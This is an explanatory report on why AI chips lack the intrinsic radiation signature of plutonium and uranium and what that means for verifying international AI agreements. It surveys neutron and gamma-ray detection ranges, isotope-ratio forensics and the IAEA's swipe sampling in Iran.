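# Why AI chips lack the built-in detectable signature of nuclear material

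## What counts as a signature, and why agreements on AI would need one

Nuclear weapons need uranium or plutonium, and the largest AI systems need specialised computer chips. People who want to limit either technology have therefore focused on these physical ingredients, which inspectors can count. Uranium and plutonium are radioactive, and an instrument outside a closed container can often detect the radiation. AI chips are made of silicon, copper and other ordinary electronics materials, and they give off no comparable radiation. This difference matters for any agreement that requires one country to find, count or recognise chips that another country holds.

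### Fissile material and AI chips

Fissile material is uranium or plutonium that can sustain the chain reaction of a nuclear weapon. Mined uranium must be enriched before it can do this. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the lighter of uranium's two main isotopes (atoms of one element that differ in mass). Plutonium forms inside nuclear reactors. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes obtaining weapon-usable material as the hardest step in making a bomb, harder than designing or assembling one. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian, therefore concentrates on the material. States declare how much they hold and where, and inspectors measure it on site. Baker adds that uranium and plutonium are rare and emit radiation, which makes them "unusually easy to track".

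An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of large AI models. Computing capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Eight of them share a server, a metal case that also holds ordinary processors, memory and fans. The whole server is rated at 10.2 kilowatts (Parshall, *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, 2026). Operators stack servers in racks, which fill the halls of data centres. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites a large Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s, which would consume more than 25 megawatts before networking, storage and cooling.

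### Signatures and ways of detecting them

A signature is a measurable trace from which someone can infer that an object is present, or what it is. An *intrinsic signature* comes from the object's material, so the owner cannot switch it off. Plutonium, for example, decays at the same rate wherever it is kept, and shielding absorbs some of the radiation but does not stop the decay. An *operating signature* exists only while a device runs. A working server gives off heat and radio noise, which fade when it is switched off. An *engineered signature* is a trace or reply that someone deliberately added so that others could detect or identify the object. It can be as simple as a serial number or as elaborate as a chip's cryptographically signed reply to a query.

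Passive detection means measuring what an object emits by itself, as a Geiger counter or a thermal camera does. Active detection means sending radiation or radio waves at the object and measuring what comes back or passes through, as an airport X-ray machine does. Both methods have to separate the object's signal from the background, which is the radiation or radio noise already present. Soil, concrete and cosmic rays produce some radiation everywhere, so a weak source, or a strong one far away, can go undetected.

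### Four questions inside one word

The word "detectable" covers at least four different questions.

| Question | Plutonium | AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| Is something there? | A neutron detector beside a closed steel drum registers more neutrons than the background. | A customs officer who suspects a carton has to open it or X-ray it. |
| What kind of thing is it? | The energies of the gamma rays show that the drum holds plutonium and not, say, hospital waste. | The model number on the circuit board shows that the carton holds an H100 and not an ordinary graphics card. |
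| Which individual item is it? | Two drums from one batch give almost the same readings, so inspectors go by tags and seals. | Two H100s do the same arithmetic, so an auditor goes by serial numbers. |
| From how far away can one tell? | Metres or tens of metres with a portable detector. | Arm's length for a serial number, but orbit for a data centre with ten thousand chips at work. |

At short range, radiation is good evidence that nuclear material is present and of what kind it is, but poor evidence of which particular item it is. This is one reason the IAEA does not rely on radiation alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists in its notes the more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and more than 23,000 seals used in nuclear safeguards.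 Chips are nearly the opposite case, because a serial number identifies a chip to anyone who already has it in hand but does not help anyone find it.

Inspectors can also learn what uranium could be used for by measuring its enrichment, because weapons need a much higher level than power stations. According to AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, inspectors in a data centre would have much more trouble telling chips with a permitted use from chips with a forbidden one. The same H100 can train a prohibited model one day and serve a chatbot the next, so even a perfect chip detector would not show whether a chip's use was permitted.

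### Why proposals for agreements rest on chips

AI developers need data, algorithms and computing power, but only computing power is a physical object. Anyone can easily copy a published algorithm or dataset, and the copies can't be recalled. Sastry and colleagues argue that computing power is a better point of control because it is detectable, excludable (whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it) and quantifiable (regulators can count chips and compare their speed and memory). They also cite its concentrated supply chain. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes.

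Proposals for international agreements have followed this reasoning. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight of them in *How to Catch a GPU* and found that they largely rely on controlling hardware. Seven include on-site inspectors, and seven include a registry of chip locations. Some would cover even small clusters. Under the MIRI draft, a cluster could go unregistered only if it had no more than 16 H100-equivalents, or two H100 servers. Parshall calculates that a single newer Nvidia server with eight B200 chips exceeds that limit, at about 18 H100-equivalents.

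Parshall uses two arms-control terms for what such a regime has to establish: "correctness", meaning that the owners of known chips use them as declared, and "completeness", meaning that the inspectors know about all the chips that matter. A registry helps with correctness but cannot by itself establish completeness, because it omits undeclared chips. Using data collected by the research organisation Epoch AI, Koopmanschap and Barten put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of these to an owning company, but the large data centres it had identified housed only 15 per cent of the total. Between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips had no known owner. Epoch AI used public sources and looked only for large sites, so an intelligence agency would presumably do better. Even so, a state could hide a few thousand undeclared chips within the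 uncertainty of the count.

New production is easier to track than existing hidden capacity because few factories can make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden capacity to fail first as the permitted cluster size shrinks. A signature would be most useful in that search.

### What "detectable" refers to

Sastry and colleagues call AI supercomputers "highly detectable" because they use tens of thousands of chips and dozens of megawatts of electricity, occupy buildings the size of several football fields, cost up to several billion dollars to build, and leave a trail of permits. These are all properties of an installation rather than of a chip. Sastry and colleagues later add that the concentrated supply chain makes computing power easier to detect, but this concerns factories and sales. Their argument does not rely on chips revealing their presence through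 emissions, as plutonium does.

The claim is also comparative. In their ranking of the inputs to AI, computing power scores "high" on detectability while data and algorithms score "low". That ranking is hard to dispute, but chips could be easier to find than algorithms and still be hard to find. In an appendix comparing chips with uranium, they concede that chips are harder to detect at ports and border crossings than nuclear material because chips are not radioactive. They add that many nuclear inspection methods would not carry over, since these depend on matching radioactive emissions to the properties of uranium and plutonium.

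Later writers have used "detectable" in the same sense. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* calls computing power detectable because large-scale development needs physical resources, often in large clusters and data centres. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, calls it detectable because training runs need infrastructure that uses a great deal of power.

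A data centre loses this kind of detectability when its chips are dispersed. If a kilogram of plutonium is split into ten parts, each part still emits radiation, though less than the whole. But twenty thousand chips spread over a thousand ordinary buildings no longer have a cooling plant that a satellite can pick out, and a chip in a suitcase has no building or power supply to detect. Sastry and colleagues recognise part of this danger, warning that training spread across many sites could undermine detection and that operators might conceal a data centre underground or inside another industrial facility.

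### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

Writers on AI have drawn on nuclear history for more than the control of chips. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. They fall into four areas: the early years of a transformative technology, international security strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Several of the works treat the control of chips as the counterpart to the control of fissile material. For example, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes "compute security" modelled on how states guard fissile material, which requires knowing where the high-end chips are.

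Critics often object that AI and nuclear technology are too different to compare. Hatz replies that much of the literature does not depend on their being alike. Writers draw on nuclear history for concepts such as deterrence, for warnings about what failed, and for proof that governments once took very ambitious proposals seriously. They can also learn from the differences. This is a good defence of the comparison as a way of thinking, but it is less useful for borrowing an inspection method, because a method that measures radiation works only on radioactive material.

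Baker defends the more practical use. He reviewed how nonproliferation treaties, American and Soviet (later Russian) arms limits, and nuclear test bans were verified, and found that the strongest verification system of each type had no known major failure. He concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying rules on AI training would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. That preparation is substantial and includes developing secure mechanisms, built into the chips, for checking what the chips have done. In this report's terms, Baker is counting on an engineered signature and on inspectors who have access to the hardware.

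His history also shows the limits of radiation detection. Inspectors could use it to check material near them, but not to find material hidden elsewhere in a country. The older IAEA system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to a weapon despite inspections. To find secret sites, the agency relies on tips from national intelligence services.

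*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues the opposite. It contends that AI has uses across the economy and that its strategic value grows by degrees, whereas a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not. Above all, it argues, AI has no input that a few states can withhold as they withhold plutonium and enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but the concentration of their manufacture is temporary, and reports describe large-scale smuggling of advanced Nvidia chips to China despite export controls. How long the concentration will last is uncertain, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect it to hold for the coming years. The smuggling is harder to dismiss, and it is consistent with what Sastry and colleagues concede about ports.

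Part of the disagreement comes from treating nuclear verification as one thing. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) distinguishes the IAEA's work inside states, which aims to catch the diversion of nuclear material, from arms control between states, which checks things like the number of deployed weapons. Satellites alone were enough to verify some arms control treaties, because missiles and their launchers are large. A limit on very large data centres would resemble those treaties and could work without a signature in the chip. A limit of 16 chips is closer to nuclear material accounting, where an inspector can identify plutonium with an instrument and doesn't have to rely on the owner's declaration. Does an AI chip, switched on or off, have any trace that inspectors could use as they use radiation?

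## The neutrons and gamma rays that nuclear material emits

Inspectors look for neutrons and gamma rays. Uranium and plutonium also emit alpha particles (helium nuclei) and beta particles (mostly electrons), but matter stops these quickly. An alpha particle from plutonium travels less than four centimetres in air and less than a tenth of a millimetre inside plutonium oxide, according to Ensslin's *The Origin of Neutron Radiation*, a chapter of the Los Alamos manual on measuring nuclear material. Neutrons and gamma rays have no electric charge and penetrate much further, so some pass through a container's wall and reach a detector outside.

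### Spontaneous fission

Plutonium's neutrons come mostly from spontaneous fission, in which a nucleus splits in two without anything striking it. Ensslin compares the nucleus to a drop of liquid. The strong nuclear force holds the protons and neutrons together much as surface tension holds a drop, while the positively charged protons repel one another. In the heaviest elements, the attraction barely outweighs the repulsion. Occasionally a nucleus stretches, narrows in the middle and splits, and the two fragments emit neutrons and gamma rays almost at once.

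A nucleus must pass an energy barrier to split. It lacks the energy to go over the barrier, but under quantum mechanics it has a small chance of going through. That chance depends very strongly on the numbers of protons and neutrons. A gram of plutonium-240 emits 1,020 neutrons per second through spontaneous fission, while a gram of plutonium-239 emits only about 0.02, although the two isotopes differ by a single neutron. Plutonium-239 has an odd number of neutrons, and the unpaired one raises the barrier.

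Weapon-grade plutonium is mainly plutonium-239, but nearly all of its neutrons come from the small share of plutonium-240. In *Detecting Nuclear Warheads*, a joint American and Soviet study of how to verify limits on nuclear weapons, Fetter, Frolov and colleagues (1990) calculated that a kilogram of plutonium with a 6 per cent share of plutonium-240 emits about 56,000 neutrons per second, about 55,000 of them from the plutonium-240. A kilogram of weapon-grade uranium emits 1.6 neutrons per second, 35,000 times fewer. The Congressional Research Service's *Detection of Nuclear Weapons and Materials* (2010) gives about 60,000 for plutonium and 3 for uranium, a ratio of 20,000. Counting neutrons therefore works well for finding plutonium but poorly for finding uranium.

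### Gamma decay

Gamma rays are photons, like visible light, but each carries at least tens of thousands of times as much energy. Most gamma rays from nuclear material follow some other type of decay. For example, when a plutonium nucleus emits an alpha particle, it turns into a uranium nucleus. *Emission and Absorption of Radiation* (Fetter and Mozley, 1990) explains that the alpha particle does not always carry away all the energy released. When it doesn't, the uranium nucleus gives off the rest as one or more gamma rays.

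The new nucleus is usually radioactive too, so it decays in turn. The decay chains of uranium and plutonium contain up to 14 radioactive products, several of which emit stronger gamma rays than the original isotope. Some decays produce no gamma ray. Reilly notes in another chapter of the Los Alamos manual that uranium-235's most intense gamma ray accompanies 54 per cent of its decays.

### Why nobody can switch the radiation off

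Nobody can predict when a particular nucleus will decay, but a large number of them decay at a very regular rate. Fetter and Mozley's formula for it amounts to this:

decays per second = N × 0.693 / half-life

Here N is the number of atoms present, and the half-life is the time, in seconds, in which half of them decay. The formula contains no temperature, pressure or voltage that an owner could adjust. Someone can melt plutonium, dissolve it in acid or turn it into an oxide, but the nuclei go on decaying as before, because chemistry rearranges only the electrons around them.

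Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so each kilogram undergoes about 2.3 trillion decays per second. Uranium-235 has a half-life of 704 million years, and each kilogram undergoes about 80 million. Neither rate changes much within a human lifetime. Plutonium-240 has a half-life of roughly 6,600 years, so a store of plutonium loses only about 0.3 per cent of its neutron output in thirty years.

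For Fetter and colleagues, the same property was a drawback. They wanted a portable neutron source to irradiate suspected weapons, and rejected radioactive isotopes partly because these "cannot be turned off" and would endanger people nearby. An electrical neutron generator is safer because an operator can cut its power.

### How far away the signal equals the background

Most background neutrons come from cosmic rays. Fetter and colleagues began by asking at what distance the source and the background contribute equally.

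Suppose a source emits S neutrons per second in all directions. At a distance of r metres they have spread over a sphere with an area of 4πr² square metres, so the number crossing each square metre per second is S / (4πr²). Suppose also that b background neutrons cross each square metre per second, and that the detector registers both kinds equally well. The signal equals the background when

S / (4πr²) = b

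and solving for the distance gives

r = √(S / (4πb))

Fetter and colleagues invented four model warheads, two with plutonium and two with uranium, to bracket the radiation that real warheads might emit, not to serve as realistic designs. Each plutonium model emits about 400,000 neutrons per second. Some of these come from spontaneous fission, and others are released when neutrons split more nuclei on their way out. A typical background at sea level is 50 neutrons per square metre per second. With these numbers, the formula gives √(400,000 / (4π × 50)), or about 25 metres, as the distance at which the warhead and the background contribute equally.

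The signal changes quickly on either side of that distance. At 10 metres it is more than six times the background, at 50 metres a quarter of it, and at 100 metres about 6 per cent. At one kilometre it would be less than a thousandth of the background, even if the air absorbed nothing. A fission neutron travels about 250 metres on average before the air absorbs it, so Fetter and colleagues apply their formula only up to about 100 metres.

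Because the formula contains a square root, a source has to be four times as strong to be detectable from twice as far away. The range also falls with the square root of the background. Close to a nuclear reactor, the neutron background can be up to 100 times the normal level, which would cut the range from 25 metres to 2.5. The background also rises with altitude and towards the magnetic poles.

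### What longer counting adds

An inspector can detect a signal weaker than the background by measuring for long enough, if the average background is steady and well known. A detector that registers 100 background neutrons in one minute may register 90 or 110 in the next, and the signal has to stand out from these chance fluctuations.

The number of counts from the source grows in proportion to the counting time, t. The fluctuations grow only with the square root of t, so patience helps. Fetter and colleagues required the signal to be five times the typical fluctuation, a level that chance alone would reach fewer than three times in ten million. If the detector has area A and registers a fraction e of the neutrons that strike it, the condition at the greatest possible distance is

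A e S t / (4πr²) = 5 √(A e b t)

which gives

r = √(S / (20π)) × (A e t / b)^(1/4)

The range grows only as the fourth root of the counting time, so doubling the range takes 16 times as long. The fourth root combines two square roots, one from the fluctuations in the count and the other from the neutrons spreading over a sphere. The range depends on detector area in the same way, so doubling it with a larger detector takes 16 times the area.

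The study's transportable detector weighed about 100 kilograms, had an area of 0.3 square metres and registered 14 per cent of the neutrons that struck it. With these values and a one-minute count, the formula gives 38 metres for a plutonium model, which the paper rounds to 40. The table shows the paper's other results. In each range, the lower figure is for a hand-held detector of about 10 kilograms and the higher figure is for the transportable one.

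| Counting time | Plutonium models, by neutrons | Uranium model with added uranium-238, by gamma rays | Worst-case uranium model, by neutrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 5–15 m | 3–5 m | under 0.1 m |
| 1 minute | 15–40 m | 8–15 m | 0.1–0.3 m |
| 1 hour | 40–110 m | 20–40 m | 0.4–0.9 m |

Fetter and colleagues call these distances theoretical maxima because in many places the background varies or is not well known. This matters most for the longest counts. At 110 metres the plutonium signal is only about 5 per cent of the background, so a 5 per cent drift in the background during the one-hour count could hide a warhead or be mistaken for one. Detecting the plutonium at a kilometre would take most of a year of counting, even with a perfectly constant background and no air between the warhead and the detector.

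For plutonium, the authors thought that their neutron ranges could be at most twice the true values. They were much less sure of the gamma-ray ranges, which depend more on how a weapon is built, and regarded them as approximate lower bounds.

### How gamma rays identify the material

A neutron count gives little indication of what emitted the neutrons. Fission neutrons have a broad spread of energies that is similar for all the relevant isotopes, and most neutron detectors don't record energy. Gamma rays are much more informative. A nucleus can hold only certain amounts of internal energy, and when it drops from one level to another, it emits a photon that carries the difference. Each isotope has its own levels and therefore its own set of gamma-ray energies. The Congressional Research Service describes this gamma-ray spectrum as the only means of identifying an isotope outside a laboratory.

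Physicists measure these energies in millions of electronvolts (MeV). Fetter and Mozley list the ones most useful for detection:

| Isotope present | Gamma-ray energy | Nucleus whose decay leads to it |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 | 0.186 MeV | Uranium-235 itself |
| Uranium-238 | 1.001 MeV | Protactinium-234m, a decay product |
| Plutonium-239 | 0.414 and 0.769 MeV | Plutonium-239 itself |
| Plutonium-241 | 0.662 MeV | Americium-241, a decay product |

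An inspector plots the number of gamma rays against their energy and looks for peaks. Peaks at 0.414 and 0.769 MeV indicate plutonium-239, whatever the label on the container. A single peak can mislead. One at about 0.662 MeV, for example, may come from caesium-137, a common industrial and medical source, so analysts compare several peaks. The relative heights of the peaks show the proportions of the isotopes, which help establish where the material came from.

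How well gamma rays identify an isotope depends on the detector. Large sheets of plastic are cheap and catch many gamma rays, but they blur neighbouring peaks together, often so badly that nobody can identify the isotope. High-purity germanium records sharp peaks, but it is expensive and heavy, comes in small pieces, and works only at very low temperatures. The hand-held germanium detector in the 1990 calculations had a hundredth of the area of the transportable gamma-ray detector. The natural background of gamma rays is also more than 1,000 times as strong as that of neutrons. For these reasons, an inspector usually has to come closer to identify plutonium than to notice that something is emitting neutrons.

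### A test on a real warhead

In July 1989, American and Soviet scientists tried both methods on a cruise missile with a real nuclear warhead aboard the Soviet cruiser *Slava* in the Black Sea. All the participants knew which launcher held the missile.

The American team set a portable germanium detector on the launch tube. Fetter, Cochran and colleagues (1990) reported in *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* that the gamma rays revealed both uranium-235 and plutonium-239. The team estimated that the same equipment could probably have identified both isotopes from four metres away.

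The Soviet team flew past the ship in helicopters carrying neutron detectors. In *The Black Sea Experiment*, a 2009 reprint of their 1990 article, Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues divided the ship into ten zones and required a reading above the background of about three times the typical fluctuation to count as a detection. From about 30 metres, the zone with the warhead gave 6.87 counts per second above the background, against a threshold of 2.49. From about 76 metres, it gave 2.92 against a threshold of 2.73. Each pass spent only about ten seconds on that zone, but the detector was large, about 2.5 square metres according to Fetter and colleagues.

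The more distant result only narrowly passed the threshold. By the inverse-square rule, 6.87 counts at 30 metres should fall to about 1.1 at 76 metres, well under the threshold. The quoted distances are approximate and were measured to the ship rather than the warhead, which may explain part of the difference, but a random upward fluctuation probably contributed. The system's designers hoped to detect a single warhead at 100 to 150 metres, where they expected a signal of at most 10 per cent of the background.

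Belyaev and colleagues also state that the system found nuclear weapons aboard several American ships in the Mediterranean in 1978 and 1979. The crews presumably had not agreed to be scanned, so those flights would be a better test of covert detection than the *Slava* experiment was. The article names four ships but gives no readings, so the claim is hard to assess.

### Tens of metres, and sometimes less

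Baker's remark that uranium and plutonium are "unusually easy to track" holds at the range of a doorway, a vehicle gate or a slow pass by a ship, but not across a city or a country. A transportable detector that can find a plutonium warhead within 40 metres in one minute covers about 5,000 square metres per stop. Searching 100 square kilometres would therefore take at least 20,000 stops, or two weeks without a break, even if no building blocked the neutrons. A country the size of France would need more than 100 million stops. This may help explain why the IAEA relies on intelligence tips to find secret sites.

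Meduza's *The U.S. says Russia is building a nuclear weapon for space* (2026) gives an even lower estimate of the range. It reports that a weapon's radiation barely differs from the background at 10 to 20 metres, depending on whether the weapon contains plutonium or uranium. Shielding weakens the signal further.

Uranium is harder to detect. Fetter and colleagues designed their worst-case uranium model to emit as little as possible, and it gives off 30 neutrons per second. At that rate, the signal would equal the background at a distance of 0.2 metres. They called the model "virtually undetectable" and accepted that someone could probably build such a warhead, but they doubted that the American or Soviet arsenal contained one. Real uranium often contains isotopes that are easier to detect. Uranium-238 emits a gamma ray at 1.001 MeV, and uranium that has passed through a reactor picks up traces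 of uranium-232. Less than one part per billion of uranium-232 leads to a very penetrating gamma ray, at 2.614 MeV, that a detector could register tens of metres away.

Inspectors have missed uranium in practice. Meduza recounts that in 2002, ABC News journalists sent 15 pounds (about 7 kilograms) of depleted uranium through the Port of New York in a shipping container. Customs officers had marked the container as high-risk and screened it, but their equipment did not detect the uranium. Depleted uranium cannot fuel a bomb, so it was only a stand-in for material that can. The test still shows that officers can screen a suspicious container from a few metres away and miss several kilograms of radioactive metal.

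### Does active detection reach further?

Active detection can compensate for uranium's weak emissions. An operator fires neutrons or high-energy photons at an object to split some of the nuclei inside, then measures the neutrons that come out. Fetter and colleagues calculated that this would reveal the fissile material in any unshielded warhead, including the worst-case uranium model, from about 10 metres.

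The range is short because the beam spreads out on its way to the object and the neutrons spread out again on their way back. Huber (2026), in *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation*, notes that the signal falls with the fourth power of the distance, so doubling the distance leaves a sixteenth of the signal. A more powerful beam would extend the range, but too much power would endanger people or electronics. In 2010 the Congressional Research Service described an American project that aimed to detect fissile material up to a kilometre away with a photon beam. Huber writes that such systems for screening cargo or searching from a distance have still not gone beyond demonstration. Operators do routinely use active neutron methods to measure nuclear waste, but the waste sits right next to the instrument.

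Detection over kilometres may be possible in space, using a method unavailable to inspectors on the ground. Danagoulian (2025), in *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with Cosmic Protons*, calculated that a small satellite could recognise a thermonuclear weapon aboard another satellite from four kilometres away in about a week. Fast protons trapped in the Earth's radiation belts would strike the weapon's uranium and knock out neutrons, so the method does not rely on the weapon's own decay. The average output would be some four million neutrons per second, ten times that of the plutonium models. No air would absorb them, and the proposed detector would reject neutrons arriving from other directions. Even so, Danagoulian expects it to register only about five neutrons from the weapon in that week.

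### What newer detectors have improved

Most of the calculations above are more than thirty years old. In *Nondestructive Assay of Nuclear Materials for Safeguards and Security*, the new edition of the Los Alamos manual, Geist, Santi and Swinhoe (2024) write that the basic physics has not changed since the first edition in 1991, but that instruments and analysis methods have advanced a great deal. These improvements have mainly given inspectors more information about nearby material.

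*Detecting and characterizing special nuclear material for nuclear nonproliferation applications* (Pozzi, He and colleagues, 2023) describes tests of several prototype instruments on kilogram quantities of plutonium and uranium at a site in Nevada. One instrument made gamma-ray images of two plutonium objects from a metre away in an hour, with enough detail to show a slight dent where one object had a hole 1.3 centimetres wide. Another, a hand-held device that forms images from both neutrons and gamma rays, was tested on a can of plutonium oxide that emitted about 400,000 neutrons per second, the same as the plutonium models of 1990. In 18 hours at 63 centimetres, the device located the plutonium correctly, and its gamma-ray spectrum clearly showed several of plutonium-239's characteristic energies. Forming an image takes far more neutrons than detecting a source, so these times do not mean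 that detection has become slower. To get this much detail, however, the researchers still had their instruments a metre or less from the plutonium.

Some researchers are trying to detect radiation from farther away. *Remote detection of radioactive material using a short pulse CO2 laser* (2024) describes a method based on radiation's effects on the surrounding air. A laser pulse sets off small sparks where radiation has knocked electrons loose, and an instrument beside the laser measures the light that returns. The paper projects that a developed version could detect a millicurie of caesium-137 (37 million decays per second) from 100 metres, which it describes as far beyond the range of the best current detectors.

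Short-range instruments are also useful when inspectors already know which objects to check. *Ceci n'est pas une bombe* (2023) describes a mock inspection that the UN Institute for Disarmament Research staged in March 2023 at a former military site in Menzingen, Switzerland. The hosts led the inspectors to selected objects in storage, and the inspectors took neutron and gamma-ray measurements to confirm that none was a nuclear weapon.

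## Isotope ratios and traces that show where nuclear material came from

The inspectors at Menzingen had the objects in front of them, but in other cases the material is gone before inspectors arrive, and a radiation detector has almost nothing to measure. Often a few grains of dust remain, and the isotopes in a single grain can show whether someone enriched the uranium or used it in a reactor.

### How enrichment and reactors change the ratio

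An isotope ratio is the number of atoms of one isotope in a sample divided by the number of atoms of another. According to the Congressional Research Service, natural uranium is 0.7 per cent uranium-235 and 99.3 per cent uranium-238, a ratio of about 0.007. This ratio is almost the same in uranium from mines all over the world. In uranium enriched to 90 per cent, a typical level for weapons, the ratio is 9.

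Chemical processing barely changes this ratio, because isotopes of one element have the same electrons and react in nearly the same way. Enrichment plants separate them by their small difference in mass. A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas at high speed. The slightly heavier molecules containing uranium-238 drift towards the wall, leaving the gas nearer the middle a little richer in uranium-235. One centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so operators connect many of them in a cascade. The leftover gas is depleted uranium, which has less than the natural share of uranium-235. A ratio well above 0.007 shows that someone enriched the uranium.

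Reactors leave a different mark by creating new isotopes in their fuel. A uranium-238 nucleus that absorbs a neutron turns into plutonium-239 within days. Some of that plutonium absorbs another neutron without splitting and becomes plutonium-240, so the proportion of plutonium-240 rises the longer the fuel stays in the reactor. *Applications of Fission* (2024) puts the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 at less than 7 per cent in weapon-grade plutonium and about 25 per cent in reactor-grade plutonium. In its calculations, the ratio depends almost entirely on how many neutrons have passed through the fuel, not on how enriched the fuel was. An operator who wants weapon-grade plutonium has to take the fuel out early, and the low ratio is lasting evidence of this. Some uranium-235 nuclei also absorb a neutron without splitting and become uranium-236, which is almost absent from natural uranium.

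Other ratios work as clocks. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. If a sample starts without americium, then after t years

americium-241 / plutonium-241 = 2^(t/14) − 1

if one ignores the much slower decay of the americium. Equal amounts of the two mean that 14 years have passed, and three times as much americium means 28. *Applications of Nuclear Physics* (2017) describes how investigators could use this ratio after a nuclear explosion, to work out from the debris how long ago the plutonium left its reactor. Chemical purification removes the americium and restarts the clock, so strictly speaking the ratio dates the last purification.

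Analysts can combine several ratios to reconstruct more of the material's history. Jung, Figueroa and Göttsche (2024), in *Towards inferring reactor operations from high-level waste*, developed two statistical models to do this. One identifies which of three reactor types produced a sample of waste and estimates the fuel's energy yield, original enrichment, average power density and time since leaving the reactor. The other analyses a mixture of two batches of waste. The study was purely computational, so it did not show how well the models would work on real waste.

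### From a cotton cloth to a state's declaration

The IAEA's *Swipe Check* traces its sampling method to Iraq in the 1990s. Inspectors could not take conventional samples at a bombed nuclear facility, so they wiped objects from it with cotton towels. The towels picked up uranium of every kind from depleted to highly enriched.

Inspectors now carry sealed kits, each with two pairs of latex gloves, 6 to 10 cotton cloths and bags. Technicians pack the kits in a clean room, because a stray particle could spoil the result. At the site, an inspector wipes surfaces in several places, bags the cloths and seals them in an outer bag.

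The cloths go to the agency's laboratory in Seibersdorf, Austria. Staff there replace the names of the country and site with a code, screen the cloths for radioactivity and for the main elements, and send some to partner laboratories. The IAEA's *How Environmental Sampling Helps Verify the Peaceful Use of Nuclear* reports 24 partner laboratories in 11 countries. The agency also mixes in control samples to check the partners' accuracy.

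Analysts next search the dust for uranium particles. *Environmental sample analysis*, by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, describes how the centre's laboratory in Karlsruhe does this. A secondary ion mass spectrometer fires a beam of ions at the dust and knocks out charged atoms. A magnetic field bends the paths of lighter atoms more sharply than those of heavier ones, which separates the isotopes. On a first pass, the instrument locates the uranium among millions of dust particles and estimates its enrichment. The analysts then aim a fine beam at single particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across and measure all the uranium isotopes at once. The two passes together can take less than 24 hours.

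Some laboratories also dissolve a whole cloth and measure the average isotope ratio. This is more sensitive but can hide a mixture, because one particle of highly enriched uranium among thousands of natural ones would hardly shift the average.

The IAEA can detect less than a trillionth of a gram of uranium or plutonium in this way. A trillionth of a gram of pure uranium-235 contains about 2.5 billion atoms, but only about one decays every five months, so a Geiger counter is useless. A mass spectrometer counts the atoms themselves, so it doesn't have to wait for decays. *Single Particle Uranium Analysis by Triple Quadrupole Time of Flight Mass Spectrometry* (2026) calls both particle methods now in use expensive and time-consuming. Oak Ridge National Laboratory has been working on a faster method. It can tell natural, depleted and low-enriched uranium apart, according to *High-Throughput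 Isotopic Analysis of Uranium Particles* (Chasse, 2025).

Finally, the agency compares the results with the state's declaration of its nuclear material and activities. If the particles match nothing declared, the declaration may be incomplete. But particles can also travel on equipment, so a mismatch does not prove that anyone enriched uranium where an inspector found them. Whether particles had arrived on equipment became the central question in Iran.

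### The particles found in Iran

In February 2003 Iran acknowledged that it was building two centrifuge plants at Natanz. It described the programme as its own work, based on published information, and said that it had never tested a centrifuge with nuclear material. Between March and June, inspectors took swipe samples at the smaller plant to establish a baseline before any uranium arrived. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), a report to its governing board that August, the samples contained particles of highly enriched uranium (20 per cent uranium-235 or more), a material Iran had not declared. The agency told Iran of the finding on 11 June, two weeks before Iran fed uranium into the first centrifuge there.

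Iran replied that the particles must have arrived on imported centrifuge parts. This contradicted its account of a home-grown programme, and in August it admitted that it had obtained centrifuge drawings through a foreign intermediary around 1987. Iran was also under pressure because the agency's experts had recognised the machines as an early European design and judged that nobody could have developed them that far without testing them with uranium.

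Inspectors also wanted to take swipe samples at a workshop of the Kalaye Electric Company in Tehran, where Iran had made centrifuge parts. Iran refused in March and agreed in August, after moving equipment out and renovating one of the buildings. The swipes still picked up low-enriched and highly enriched uranium particles that matched nothing in Iran's declarations. On 21 October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium hexafluoride in 1999 and 2002. In a second report that November, the IAEA added that the tests had used 1.9 kilograms of the gas, which Iran had earlier said was lost through leaking valves.

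The same report contains a plainer case of a sample contradicting a declaration. Iran had denied ever making uranium tetrafluoride, a compound used to produce uranium hexafluoride. In July 2003, analysis of nuclear waste found uranium tetrafluoride that contained depleted uranium. The following month, Iran admitted it had made the compound in experiments.

The origin of the highly enriched particles took longer to establish. By November 2004 the agency had taken about 300 samples. The IAEA (2004) reported several distinct groups:

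| Uranium-235 in the particles | Where inspectors found them |
|---|---|
| Under 20 per cent | Most of the contamination on parts made in Iran |
| About 36 per cent | The Kalaye workshop, mainly in one room, and balancing machines moved from there |
| About 54 per cent | Imported parts and rotors built from them, with some at Kalaye and Natanz |
| Up to about 70 per cent | Imported parts, the Kalaye workshop and its balancing machines |

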